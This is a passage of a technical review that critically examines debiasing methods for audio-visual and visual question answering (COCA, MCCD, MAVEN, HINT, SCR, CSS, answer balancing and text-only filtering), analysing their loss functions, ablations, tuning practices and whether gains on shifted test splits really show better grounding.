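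The counterfactual target removes legitimate knowledge as well as bias. Suppose the network is given the wrong clip and predicts "yes" with 80% probability and "no" with 20%. With 42 possible answers, the penalty is 3.24 nats. A prediction of 50% each, which has no bias towards "yes", still has a penalty of 3.04 nats, so nearly all of the penalty is for knowing that the question takes "yes" or "no". The weights use the same quantity. Lao and colleagues found that the question shortcut had an average weight of about 0.5 and concluded that language bias dominates, but the weight may partly reflect how much an intact question reveals about the type of answer.

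The replacement picture and sound also come from different clips, so a network could learn to give uncertain predictions whenever the two don't match and still use the language prior on normal clips.

Lao and colleagues tested COCA on the original MUSIC-AVQA questions, using a simple network of their own:

| Shortcuts treated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.61% |
| Question | 70.86% |
| Question with picture | 70.12% |
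| Question with sound | 70.37% |
| All three, equal weights | 71.03% |
| All three, weights set for each question | 71.64% |

The question terms alone account for 1.25 of the 2.03 points gained. The final score is 0.12 points above STG's 71.52%, a difference of about 11 questions. Adding COCA to STG raised its accuracy to 72.33%. Lao and colleagues chose the overall strength of the COCA terms by test accuracy, which may have raised the scores slightly.

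These gains are weak evidence of debiasing, because the test questions have roughly the same answer frequencies as the training questions. A network that stopped using a language prior would probably lose accuracy on such a test. COCA may have helped because it trains the network on more varied clips and questions. A split with shifted answer frequencies would be more informative, but Ma and colleagues left COCA out of their tests on MUSIC-AVQA-R because COCA's code wasn't public.

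COCA's factual terms resemble invariant grounding, a 2022 method for video question answering that Lao and colleagues cite. Invariant grounding separates the part of a video that supports the answer from the rest, replaces the rest with footage from other videos, and trains the network to keep its answer. This targets shortcuts from the background, such as a stage that often appears with a particular answer. COCA, by contrast, adds material to a clip without first identifying the irrelevant part.

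### MCCD

Ma and colleagues developed MCCD (multifaceted cycle collaborative debiasing) alongside MUSIC-AVQA-R. Their network uses ResNet-18 for the frames, VGGish for the sound and VisualBERT, a pretrained network for text and images, to combine them with the question. VisualBERT processes the inputs both together and separately. A classifier turns the combined result into 42 logits, y_m. Three small networks, the bias learners, produce logits from the question alone (y_q), the picture alone (y_v) and the sound alone (y_a). The researchers discard the bias learners after training.

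The total loss has three parts:

L = L_a + L_d + L_c

L_a is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the combined answer. L_d pushes the combined logits away from those of each learner:

L_d = (α / 3) · (1/d_q + 1/d_v + 1/d_a)

Here d_q is the Euclidean distance between y_m and y_q, and d_v and d_a are the distances for picture and sound. The closer a learner is to the combined logits, the larger the penalty. L_c keeps the three learners alike by comparing them in a cycle:

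L_c = (β / 2) · [KL(y_q ‖ y_a) + KL(y_a ‖ y_v) + KL(y_v ‖ y_q)]

Ma and colleagues set α to 0.01 and β to 0.3, and average each part over the training examples in a batch. They justify L_c by arguing that no single input is enough to choose the right answer, so predictions from single inputs should be similar.

It's unclear what bias MCCD's learners capture. Only L_a uses the correct answer, and it depends only on the combined logits. Neither the stated loss nor the published training algorithm trains the question learner to predict "yes" for "Is the violin playing?". This matters because RUBi, which also uses a question-only branch, no longer improved UpDown's score when its developers removed the branch's own answer loss. L_d may even teach MCCD's learners the opposite of a bias, because it pushes their logits away from the combined logits once those favour the right answers.

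L_c also penalises learners that capture the biases accurately. A good question-only model might assign a probability of 80% to "yes" and 20% to "no". A sound-only model doesn't receive the question, so it has to spread its probability over many answers and might assign 15% to "yes" and 10% to "no". The divergence between them is 1.48 nats, although both predictions are reasonable given each model's input.

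The distance in L_d can also grow without any change in the predictions. Suppose the combined logits and the question learner's logits are both 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which gives "yes" a probability of 88%. If the learner adds 10 to each of its logits, its probabilities stay the same, but the distance rises from 0 to 14 and the penalty almost disappears. Learners that ignored their inputs and always produced the same large logits would satisfy both L_d and L_c.

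MCCD could improve accuracy even if this happened only partly, because the extra terms also affect VisualBERT, which the learners share with the main model. A better score therefore wouldn't show that the learners had captured a language prior. Checking how often the question learner picks the usual answer would test that directly.

### MAVEN

In 2025, Ma and colleagues applied MCCD to MAVEN, a generative model that writes its answer as text. They built MAVEN on VITA, a multimodal language model, and trained it to take a question, a picture and a soundtrack together. They replaced the separate learners by prompting the same model to answer from the question, the picture or the sound alone. The stated loss again uses the correct answer only for the combined prediction. But the single-input predictions now come from the model being trained, so they are more likely to reflect its own biases.

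Ma and colleagues also replaced the distance with a divergence between probabilities:

L_d = α · [1/KL(y ‖ y_q) + 1/KL(y ‖ y_v) + 1/KL(y ‖ y_a)]

Here y is the combined prediction. Adding the same number to every logit no longer reduces the penalty, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

The new term still penalises agreement when the usual answer is right. Suppose the violin is playing and the combined prediction gives "yes" a probability of 90%. If the question-only prediction gives "yes" 80%, the divergence is 0.037 and its inverse is 27. If the question-only prediction gives "yes" 50%, the inverse is 2.7. The penalty is ten times as large when the question-only prediction reflects the real prior, even though the combined prediction is correct in both cases.

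MAVEN scored 74.66% on a sample of FortisAVQA, the later version of MUSIC-AVQA-R, and 72.92% without MCCD. The gain of 1.74 points is doubtful, because the two scores don't seem to come from the same questions. The sample has 190 questions that ask for a count from the sound and have a frequent answer. The model without MCCD is listed at 88.64% on these, which isn't possible with 190 questions, since 168 right answers would give 88.42% and 169 would give 88.95%. But 39 right answers out of 44 would give 88.64%. The full model's scores do fit the sample. Even on the same questions, 1.74 points would be a small difference, since a score near 75% on 2,123 questions has a margin of error of almost 2 points.

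### What happens without the debiasing terms

Both papers include ablations, in which the researchers remove one part of a method at a time. For MCCD, the scores are on MUSIC-AVQA-R, and for MAVEN they are on the FortisAVQA sample:

| Version | MCCD, all | MCCD, head | MCCD, tail | MAVEN, all | MAVEN, head | MAVEN, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.95% | 72.24% | 59.39% | 69.90% | 72.14% | 65.33% |
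| No question term in L_d | 65.86% | 71.72% | 57.47% | 70.09% | 72.98% | 64.18% |
| No picture term in L_d | 63.85% | 68.34% | 57.43% | 70.51% | 73.33% | 64.76% |
| No sound term in L_d | 61.75% | 66.05% | 55.61% | 65.61% | 72.98% | 50.57% |
| No L_d | 64.80% | 70.09% | 57.25% | 69.62% | 72.77% | 63.81% |
| No L_c | 65.87% | 71.40% | 57.98% | 69.43% | 71.58% | 65.04% |

In the 2024 network, L_d raises head accuracy by 2.15 points and tail accuracy by 2.14. If L_d worked by stopping the network from favouring frequent answers, we would expect it to help the tail more, so the nearly equal gains look more like a general improvement.

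MAVEN's results are more consistent with debiasing. L_d raises tail accuracy by 1.5 points and lowers head accuracy by 0.6, and the question term alone has a similar effect. But these differences are about ten questions in each group, and L_d changes overall accuracy by only 0.28 points. On the sample of original MUSIC-AVQA questions, MAVEN scores 71.06% with or without L_d. The full model scores 69.90% in this ablation and 74.66% in the main results, a much larger difference than any gain from L_d.

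In MAVEN, removing only the sound term of L_d lowers tail accuracy by 15 points, while removing all three terms lowers it by only 1.5. This is hard to explain if each term removes a separate bias. With only the question and picture terms left, L_d may push the model to rely too heavily on the sound. If so, the sound term mainly offsets a problem that the other two create.

### Adding MCCD to other networks

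Ma and colleagues describe MCCD as a method that can be added to any network, and in 2024 they added it to twelve others. On MUSIC-AVQA-R, ten of the twelve improved. The average change was +0.57 points, ranging from −1.05 for HCRN to +1.62 for LAVisH. If MCCD made no difference, ten or more would improve by luck only about 2% of the time, so it probably has a small benefit on average.

The results for individual networks are much less reliable. LAVisH scored 57.63% without MCCD in the 2024 paper and 54.88% in the 2025 paper, a difference larger than any of the gains. With MCCD, LAVisH scored 56.23% in the 2025 paper, which is below its 2024 score without MCCD.

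Small changes in overall accuracy can also hide large changes on particular question types. In 2024, MCCD raised LAVisH's tail accuracy on visual counting questions from 11.1% to 40.6%, and head accuracy rose too, which may reflect less reliance on common numbers. But accuracy on questions about whether something exists, averaged over head and tail, fell from 78.6% to 64.9%. The counting gain didn't recur in 2025, when MCCD lowered LAVisH's tail accuracy on visual counting questions from 27.9% to 23.8%. By then, the boundary between head and tail had moved, and the divergence had replaced the distance.

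### How much the network itself contributes

Ma and colleagues report that their 2024 system beat the best earlier one, LAVisH, by 9.32 points on MUSIC-AVQA-R. Without L_d, their network still leads by 7.17 points, so L_d accounts for less than a quarter of the lead. No version in the ablation leaves out both L_d and L_c, so we don't know exactly how much of the lead comes from the network alone.

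Comparing scores on the original and reworded questions helps to separate the effect of the network from that of MCCD:

| Network | Debiasing | Original wording | Reworded | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVisH | none | 73.76% | 57.63% | 16.1 |
| LAVisH | MCCD | 73.87% | 59.25% | 14.6 |
| Ma and colleagues' network | L_c only | 71.48% | 64.80% | 6.7 |
| Ma and colleagues' network | MCCD | 72.20% | 66.95% | 5.3 |
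| TSPM | none | 76.79% | 66.30% | 10.5 |
| QA-TIGER | none | 77.62% | 67.99% | 9.6 |
| Q-TriM | none | 77.68% | 70.89% | 6.8 |

MCCD reduces the drop by about 1.5 points in LAVisH, and L_d reduces it by about as much in Ma and colleagues' network. Switching from LAVisH to their network reduces it by more than 9 points, even without L_d. A likely reason is VisualBERT's pretraining on text, just as CLIP's probably helps Q-TriM. Better image features can't be the reason, because LAVisH has the stronger image encoder. Ma and colleagues also lacked the computing power to retrain LAVisH on more than two examples at a time, which may have lowered its scores.

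Their system with MCCD has the smallest drop in the table, but networks without explicit debiasing have since passed its accuracy. *Question-Aware Gaussian Experts for Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2025) introduced QA-TIGER, which uses the pretrained CLIP network for both frames and questions. It brings in the question early and learns which moments of the clip to emphasise. QA-TIGER scores 1 point higher than MCCD on the reworded questions, and Kim and Baek's Q-TriM scores nearly 4 points higher.

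The largest improvement also came without debiasing. Dehdashti's Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B reached about 96% on MUSIC-AVQA-R after training on only 8,000 questions, a quarter of the training set. Most of its ability seems to come from the pretrained models it combines. Training only the layer that passes the music to the language model, with the language model, vision encoder and Whisper encoder frozen, gave 96.0% on the available original questions. That layer has 4.6 million parameters, compared with 117 million trainable parameters in Ma and colleagues' 2024 network.

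## Whether a better score on a shifted split shows better grounding

Developers of debiasing methods usually present a higher score on a shifted split as evidence that their model now relies more on what it sees or hears. The argument has four steps:

1. Shortcuts follow the answer frequencies in the training data.
2. A shifted split has different answer frequencies.
3. A model that relies on shortcuts will therefore score low on the split.
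4. A model that scores high is therefore grounded.

Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a high score shows only that the model isn't relying on the training frequencies. The model may be grounded, or it may be using another rule that happens to work on the test.

### Guessing the opposite of the usual answer

Take the dogs that are 70% white and 30% red in training, with the shares reversed in the shifted test. Suppose a model recognises the colour in a share g of the pictures and, for the rest, answers "red" with probability r. Its accuracy is

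in-distribution: g + (1 − g)(0.7 − 0.4r)

shifted: g + (1 − g)(0.3 + 0.4r)

The model that recognises half the dogs and otherwise answers "white" scores 65% on the shifted test, as before. A model that recognises only 30% of them and otherwise answers "red" scores 79% there, 14 points higher despite its worse vision, but only 51% in-distribution. Even a model that recognises no dogs and always answers "red" scores 70% on the shifted test.

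A model's two scores add up to 1 + g, as head and tail accuracy do on two-answer questions, so a reader can calculate how many dogs the model recognises from both scores but not from the shifted score alone.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how far a system can get on VQA-CP by exploiting the fact that answers common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. They built deliberately useless systems. One ignores the image, counts how often each answer occurs in training for each question type, and picks answers at random with probability inversely proportional to that count. Another runs an ordinary UpDown network and gives its second most confident answer.

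They also tested a simple debiasing method that resembles published ones. It pairs training questions with the wrong images and trains UpDown to give the correct answer a low probability for those pairs. A number λ sets the weight of this extra loss. To measure in-distribution accuracy without retraining, they held out 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions:

| System | Held-out, all | Shifted, all | VQA v2 after retraining, all | Shifted, yes/no | Shifted, number | Shifted, other |
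|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted guesses, no image | 24.4% | 31.8% | 27.5% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| UpDown | 64.7% | 38.8% | 59.9% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| UpDown, top answer discarded | 30.9% | 40.6% | 31.8% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% |
| UpDown, wrong images, λ = 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 59.2% | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% |
| UpDown, wrong images, λ = 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% |

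On yes/no and number questions, the inverted guesses beat every published method in the comparison, including LMH. A simple classifier can identify the type of answer a question needs with over 99% accuracy, so a developer could use the inverted guesses for yes/no and number questions and plain UpDown for the rest. Given the mix of questions in the test, that system would score about 56%, slightly more than counterfactual VQA's 55.05%.

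Retraining on VQA v2, which has a weaker language prior, can hide much of the loss on held-out questions. Raising λ from 0 to 12 raises the score on the shifted test by 16.6 points and lowers it on the held-out questions by 10.5 points. After retraining on VQA v2, the drop appears to be only 2.7 points.

The dog formula doesn't apply directly to these scores because VQA scoring can credit both "yes" and "no" when annotators disagreed. The inverted guesser's yes/no scores, 55.4% held-out and 83.3% shifted, therefore add up to far more than 100%, even though it has no access to the images.

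### Choosing settings on the test questions

A developer can end up with inverted guesses unintentionally. In the experiment with wrong images, λ = 12 gives the best overall score on the shifted test, but λ = 5 is better on the held-out questions and on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. A developer who picks λ by the overall test score will choose λ = 12, which leads to more guessing. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) similarly found that debiasing methods are highly sensitive to the data that developers use to tune them.

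Teney and colleagues recommend focusing on the "other" questions, because they have so many possible answers that inverted guessing gets almost none right. When they trained and tested on these questions alone, the best λ raised shifted accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered held-out accuracy by 2.3. Some published methods did better. Gradient supervision, which learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers, gained about 1.4 points on both sets. Unshuffling, which divides the training data into groups and looks for patterns common to all of them, raised shifted accuracy by 4.7 points and lowered held-out accuracy by 0.8. Swapping common answers for rare ones can't easily produce gains on both sets, so at least some debiasing gains are probably real, though small.

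### Training a network to use the right regions

Some methods are designed to improve grounding directly, by training a network on which parts of a picture matter. If a higher score on a shifted split ever reflects better grounding, it should with these methods.

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used records of human attention, collected by having people sharpen parts of blurred pictures until they could answer the question. UpDown receives a picture as a set of detected regions, so HINT ranks the regions by how much human attention fell on them. It then measures how strongly the network's score for the correct answer responds to a small change in each region. Whenever these sensitivities rank two regions in the opposite order to human attention, HINT adds the difference between them to the loss. If people attended to the dog rather than the fence, but the sensitivities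 are 0.2 for the dog and 0.5 for the fence, the penalty is 0.3.

HINT raised UpDown's score on VQA-CP v2 from 39.5% to 46.7% using human attention records for only about 6% of the data. Training the network's attention weights to match human attention didn't help (39.4%). A network can put a high attention weight on a region and still not use it in later layers. When Selvaraju and colleagues hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the sensitivities.

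Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a network can rely on the right region and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, UpDown was sensitive to the banana in the picture but answered "hot dog", which was more common in training. Their method, SCR, first strengthens the link between the correct answer and the most important region, v\*. It then considers up to five wrong answers that score higher than the correct one, and adds a second loss:

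L_crit = Σ w(a) · [S(a, v\*) − S(correct answer, v\*)]

S is an answer's sensitivity to the region, and w(a) is larger for wrong answers that are further in meaning from the correct one. The loss falls as "hot dog" becomes less sensitive to the banana. SCR reached 49.5% on VQA-CP v2 when Wu and Mooney took the important regions from people's written explanations. But they used the test questions to compare different weights for the two losses, and 49.5% matches the best result from that comparison.

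### The same gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the regions mattered. They trained HINT and SCR with the human scores reversed, so that the networks learned to rely on irrelevant regions, and again with random scores that changed on every pass through the data. These are averages over five runs:

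| Training | VQA-CP v2, training questions | VQA-CP v2, test | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown alone | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random regions | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random regions | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
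| No regions, all answers pushed towards zero | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

On the shifted test, the choice of regions changed the score by at most 0.2 points, and none of the differences were statistically significant. The versions also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. HINT with relevant regions agreed with HINT with irrelevant or random regions on about 90% of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that HINT and SCR work as regularisers, which stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. This weakens the network's preference for "no", the more common training answer, and helps on a test where "yes" is more common. Accuracy by answer type supports this conclusion. HINT with relevant regions raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes/no questions, but only from 47.2% to 47.5% on "other" questions.

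They then removed the regions altogether. The last row of the table comes from a loss that uses only 1% of the training questions and pushes the probability of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This probably works because the push on each logit is proportional to the answer's current probability. If "no" has 90% and "yes" has 10%, "no" gets nine times the push. But if this loss and the ordinary one had equal weight and training ran to completion, every probability would halve and "no" would remain the more probable answer. The gain therefore probably depends on stopping early, which makes the lack of separate validation data matter even more.

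### Measuring grounding directly

Shrestha and colleagues also checked which region each correct answer was most sensitive to. That region was among the three most relevant for only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's. Both rates are higher than the 8% or so expected from picking a region at random, given that UpDown typically receives 36. The measure may be too strict, because several regions can overlap the same object.

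HINT improved grounding somewhat when it was trained on relevant regions. The rank correlation between its sensitivities and human attention was 0.10, compared with about zero when it was trained on irrelevant regions. The two versions scored almost the same on the shifted test, so the score did not reflect this difference in grounding.

Teaching a network where to look may still be useful. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the usual tests are unfair to such methods because the image features often lack the relevant information. If a question is about a dog and the detector misses it, guidance can't make the network use it. They found that grounding methods can be much more effective when the input contains the information.

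### When a model moves to another shortcut

A model can also score better on a shifted split by switching from the shortcut that the split targets to another that still works. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this with six text tasks in which they planted two shortcuts. In one task, a model had to work out which person a pronoun referred to, and both a particular word and matching phrases in the two sentences hinted at the answer. They debiased BERT against only the word hint.

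They measured how often the model's prediction agreed with each hint, where 50% means that the hint has no influence. The results for three of the tasks, using a product of experts, were:

| Task | Targeted hint, before → after | Other hint, before → after | Accuracy with no hints, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two sequences | 98.6% → 50.2% | 53.4% → 60.3% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
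| Compare sums of five numbers | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% → 62.7% | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Resolve a pronoun | 92.4% → 47.7% | 72.7% → 100% | 50.2% → 50.6% |

On the pronoun task, debiasing completely removed the targeted shortcut, but the model then used the other shortcut for every prediction. Its accuracy without hints stayed at chance. A test that shifted only the targeted hint would have made the debiasing look successful.

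Reliance on the other hint rose in all six tasks under both the product of experts and a method that gives less weight to examples the targeted hint makes easy. It rose in only three under a third method, which lowers the model's confidence on those examples. The model switched hints most completely on the tasks it couldn't learn. When Ravichander and colleagues planted only one hint and debiased against it, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 95.2% on the first-number task but stayed near chance on the pronoun task. Debiasing can help a model use an ability within its reach, but it doesn't give the model that ability.

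These are artificial tasks with unusually strong hints, so the size of the effect may not carry over to video. Questions about photographs provide related evidence, though, since methods that gained a lot on VQA-CP gained almost nothing on VQA-CounterExamples. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) similarly found that reducing one kind of social stereotyping in ten language models often made other kinds worse.

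The targeted bias may also remain encoded in the model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that text models with improved robustness on shifted tests encoded more information about the bias. As Ravichander and colleagues point out, a model doesn't necessarily use everything it encodes, so this is weaker evidence than a change in its answers.

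Teney and colleagues recommend testing several shifts at once. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by switching from one shortcut to another, though it can't cover regularities that nobody has noticed.

### The same checks on audio-visual splits

Inverted guessing is much less of a problem in MUSIC-AVQA-R and FortisAVQA. Ma and colleagues left the training data unchanged and report head and tail accuracy for the same trained network, so a model that favours rare answers will have a low head score. Its overall score will usually be low too, since 67% of the questions in FortisAVQA are in the head. Inverted guessing could look like progress only if the tail score were reported alone.

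A model can still score well in other ways. It can learn the usual answer to each question template, use a rule that links an instrument to an answer, or recognise a video from training. It can also improve just by understanding the reworded questions better, which is neither a shortcut nor better grounding.

The papers differ in how carefully they chose settings. For MCCD, Ma and colleagues kept the network version that did best on the validation questions, which is sound practice, but they don't say which data they used to set the weights of the two debiasing losses. They also trained with a single random seed and reported no error bars. Lao and colleagues chose COCA's strength by test accuracy, and Kim and Baek compared settings for Q-TriM on MUSIC-AVQA-R itself. Tuning on test data can inflate a score, but here it shouldn't favour models that guess answers rare in training, as it does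 on VQA-CP, because the common answers are still common in these tests.

*Knowing When to Answer* separates choosing settings from final scoring more carefully. It divides the original MUSIC-AVQA test questions into one set for each purpose, with no videos in common, and uses MUSIC-AVQA-R only for final scoring. But MUSIC-AVQA-R consists of rewordings of the original test questions, so unless the researchers removed the overlap, some of its questions share a video and an answer with the ones used to choose settings.

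Ma and colleagues also present pictures of attention weights as evidence that MCCD grounds its answers, since the weights are high on important frames and sounds. This evidence is weak because Selvaraju and colleagues found that attention weights revealed little about which regions affected UpDown's answers, and because hand-picked examples can support almost any conclusion. A better check would copy Shrestha and colleagues' experiment by giving MCCD's bias learners random inputs. If the score rose as much as with the real inputs, the gain wouldn't depend on what the learners capture. Ma and colleagues' ablations can't test this because they remove parts of the loss and don't change the learners' inputs.

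### What would support a claim of grounding

At a minimum, a claim that a method improves grounding in audio-visual questions needs these measurements, for the model with and without the method:

| Measurement | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of one trained network on frequent and rare answers, by answer type and question template | Whether the model has only changed which answer it guesses |
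| Several training runs, with settings chosen on videos that are in neither the training set nor the test set | Whether tuning or luck explains the gain |
| Accuracy without the video and sound, and with each one alone | How much the model can answer from partial input |
| The same training with random or wrong guidance | Whether the content of the guidance matters |
| Accuracy on new videos and on a shift that the method doesn't target | Whether the model has moved to another shortcut |
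| Answers before and after edits to the relevant evidence, and to something irrelevant | Whether the answer depends on the right part of the clip |

Only the edits test grounding itself. The other measurements rule out different explanations for a higher score. For "Which clarinet makes the sound first?", researchers could make one version of the clip in which the clarinets enter in the opposite order, and another in which only the background changes. The answer should change in the first version and stay the same in the second. A model should get credit only if it answers correctly for all three clips. With two clarinets to choose from, random guessing would succeed one time in eight, and a model that always gives the same answer would never succeed.

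## Debiasing by changing the training data

Researchers can reduce bias by changing the questions a network trains on, rather than how it learns from them. They can add questions to even out how often each answer occurs (balancing), add copies of examples altered so that the answer changes (counterfactual examples), or remove questions that a model can answer without the video or audio (filtering).

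### Balancing the answers in MUSIC-AVQA

Liu and colleagues balanced MUSIC-AVQA one template at a time. For the 15 templates with skewed answers, they looked for clips in which a rarer answer is correct, or made such clips themselves:

- For "Is this sound from the instrument in the video?", they gave 794 videos the soundtrack of a different instrument, so that the answer is "no". Half the time, the new instrument came from the same family, such as strings, which makes the mismatch harder to notice.
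- For "Which (instrument) makes the sound first/last?", they collected 203 videos and also mirrored them, which turns "left" into "right". The share of "simultaneously" fell from 74% to 41%.
- For counting questions, they collected 591 videos of ensembles. The answers "1" and "2" had made up 91% of the total for the number of instrument types visible, and now make up 80%.

The result, MUSIC-AVQA v2.0, has 1,204 more real videos and about 8,100 more questions than the original.

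To measure the effect of balancing, they drew two training sets of 31,513 questions each from the new data, one with the original skew and one balanced. They also made a biased and a balanced test set, and trained two networks on each training set. They refer to STG as AVST.

| Network | Training data | Biased test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVST | biased | 73.07% | 69.40% |
| AVST | balanced | 72.01% | 71.15% |
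| LAVisH | biased | 74.59% | 70.39% |
| LAVisH | balanced | 74.00% | 73.35% |

Each network does better on the test that resembles its training data. The differences look small because the two tests overlap. The biased test is a sample of 9,119 of the balanced test's 10,819 questions, so the tests differ by only 1,700 questions, mostly ones with less common answers. Subtracting the number of correct answers on the biased test from the number on the balanced test shows how many of these 1,700 each network got right. Balanced training raises accuracy on them from about 50% to 67% for AVST and from 48% to 70% for LAVisH, and lowers it by about a point or less on the other 9,119.

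Debiasing does not explain all of these changes. AVST's accuracy on audio-visual counting rises on both tests, from 63.0% to 68.9% on the balanced one and from 70.0% to 70.8% on the biased one. The balanced training set contains more ensembles, so AVST may simply have had more examples for learning to count players. On existence questions, however, its accuracy falls from 85.7% to 75.4% on the biased test and rises only from 70.2% to 71.4% on the balanced one. Balancing seems to have removed a useful prior for these questions without teaching the network much more about the clips.

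### Why even answers can still allow shortcuts

Balancing a template makes its answers equally common overall, but a model can still predict the answer from a combination of clues. Suppose 200 questions ask whether an instrument is in the video. All the clips show solos or duets, and the answer is "yes" 160 times and "no" 40 times. A researcher adds 120 questions with the answer "no", all about ensembles. There are now 160 of each answer, so always answering "yes" gets only 50%. But a model that answers "no" for ensembles and "yes" for everything else gets 280 of the 320 right, or 87.5%. Before balancing, the best shortcut was always answering "yes", which got 80%.

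MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 could contain a pattern like this, because Liu and colleagues wrote 794 "no" questions for this kind of template using newly collected videos, many of which show ensembles. Preventing it would require balancing the answers separately for solos and ensembles, then for each instrument, and so on. Nobody can balance every combination, since 22 instruments already form 231 possible pairs.

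Liu and colleagues also tested networks on 1,643 pairs of yes/no questions with the same wording but opposite answers. AVST answered both questions correctly in 52.4% of the pairs, LAVisH in 54.5%, and their own best network in 58.9%. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and a network that used only the wording would get none, so all three use the clips. They could still be using the ensemble rule, which gets a pair right whenever the "yes" clip is a solo and the "no" clip is an ensemble.

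### Masking the object or word that matters

A counterfactual example changes the evidence that an answer depends on, and changes the answer to match. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, developed an automatic way to do this for photographs, called CSS. Take the question "What color is the man's tie?", with the answer "green":

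1. Find the objects in the picture whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
2. Measure how much each object contributes to the network's probability for "green". The contribution is the sum of the derivatives of that probability with respect to the numbers that describe the object.
3. Turn the contributions into shares with the softmax function, and select the fewest objects whose shares add up to more than 65%. If three objects have contributions of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the first is enough.
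4. Remove the selected objects from the picture.
5. Give the network only the selected objects and the question. If "green" is among its top answers, the tie was probably enough to answer, so "green" is no longer correct for the picture without the tie. Otherwise, "green" stays correct.
6. Train the network on the altered picture with the new label.

CSS can alter the question instead. It masks the words that contribute most, such as "tie", but keeps the words that show the question type, such as "What color". For each training example, it picks one of the two kinds of alteration at random.

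The new label usually rules out an answer, such as "green", without giving the correct one. This avoids the cost of human annotation, but the network learns when to lower its confidence in an answer, not which other answer to give.

On VQA-CP v2, where answers that are common in training are rare in the test, the benefit of CSS depended on what it was combined with:

| System | Without CSS | With CSS |
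|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| UpDown with RUBi | 45.2% | 46.7% |
| UpDown with a product of experts | 39.9% | 48.3% |
| UpDown with LMH | 52.1% | 59.0% |

With the product of experts, masking only objects worked slightly better (49.7%) than full CSS, and masking only words helped little (40.7%). Almost all of the gain from masking objects came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 75.0%, while accuracy on questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number fell from 46.3% to 45.5%. A network would get the same result by switching to answers that were rare in training. Dancette and colleagues found that LMH with CSS hardly improved on counterexamples to other shortcuts, which also suggests this explanation. Masking random objects would show whether CSS's choice of objects matters, just as tests with random regions did for HINT and SCR.

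A follow-up, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), added contrastive training. The model learns to treat examples with the same question type and answer as similar, and their masked versions as different, although these look almost the same as the originals.

### Counterfactual videos

In video, the evidence for an answer is often an action, which masking one object can't remove. Recent methods therefore produce a second video with a different correct answer. In a simple case, Liu and colleagues swap the soundtrack but keep the picture, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

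*Taming Hallucinations* (2025) uses a generative model to edit real videos so that they show something unexpected, such as an event that violates common sense. Its training data includes 20,000 questions for reinforcement learning, each asked about a real video and an edited one, with a different correct answer for each. A model can't get both right by relying on what usually happens.

*CounterVid* (2026) generates counterfactual videos, which show a different action in the same setting. For a given question, training teaches the model to give the correct answer a higher probability with the correct video than with the counterfactual one. A model that ignores the video gives the answer the same probability in both cases, which the training objective penalises.

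Editing and generation can leave visible traces that could become a new shortcut. If the strange answer is always correct for edited clips, a model could learn to detect editing and choose the strangest option. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) avoids generated footage. It applies 14 kinds of rule-based change to public videos and derives the new answers from those changes, without human annotators or a language model. It then balances the answers, the option lengths and what the text alone suggests, which matters because a counterfactual dataset can have its own language prior.

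### Removing questions that a model can answer from the text

Filtering is simpler, since it needs no new videos. Zhang and colleagues call their version VidGround. They started with the 263,071 questions in Video-R1-260K, of which 116,248 are about videos and the rest about images. They gave GPT-5-mini only the text and kept the 181,710 questions that it got wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on those questions by reinforcement learning, and compared it with a model trained on the full set and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B before this training. These are average scores on VideoMME, VideoMMMU and MMVU:

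| Frames at test time | Before training | Full set | Filtered set | Gain over full set | Gain over model before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6% | 52.0% | 56.8% | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 56.1% | 53.9% | 58.5% | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 57.2% | 53.3% | 59.5% | 6.2 | 2.3 |

Most of the headline gain of 6.2 points comes from comparing against the full-set model, which scores 3.9 points lower than the model did before this training.

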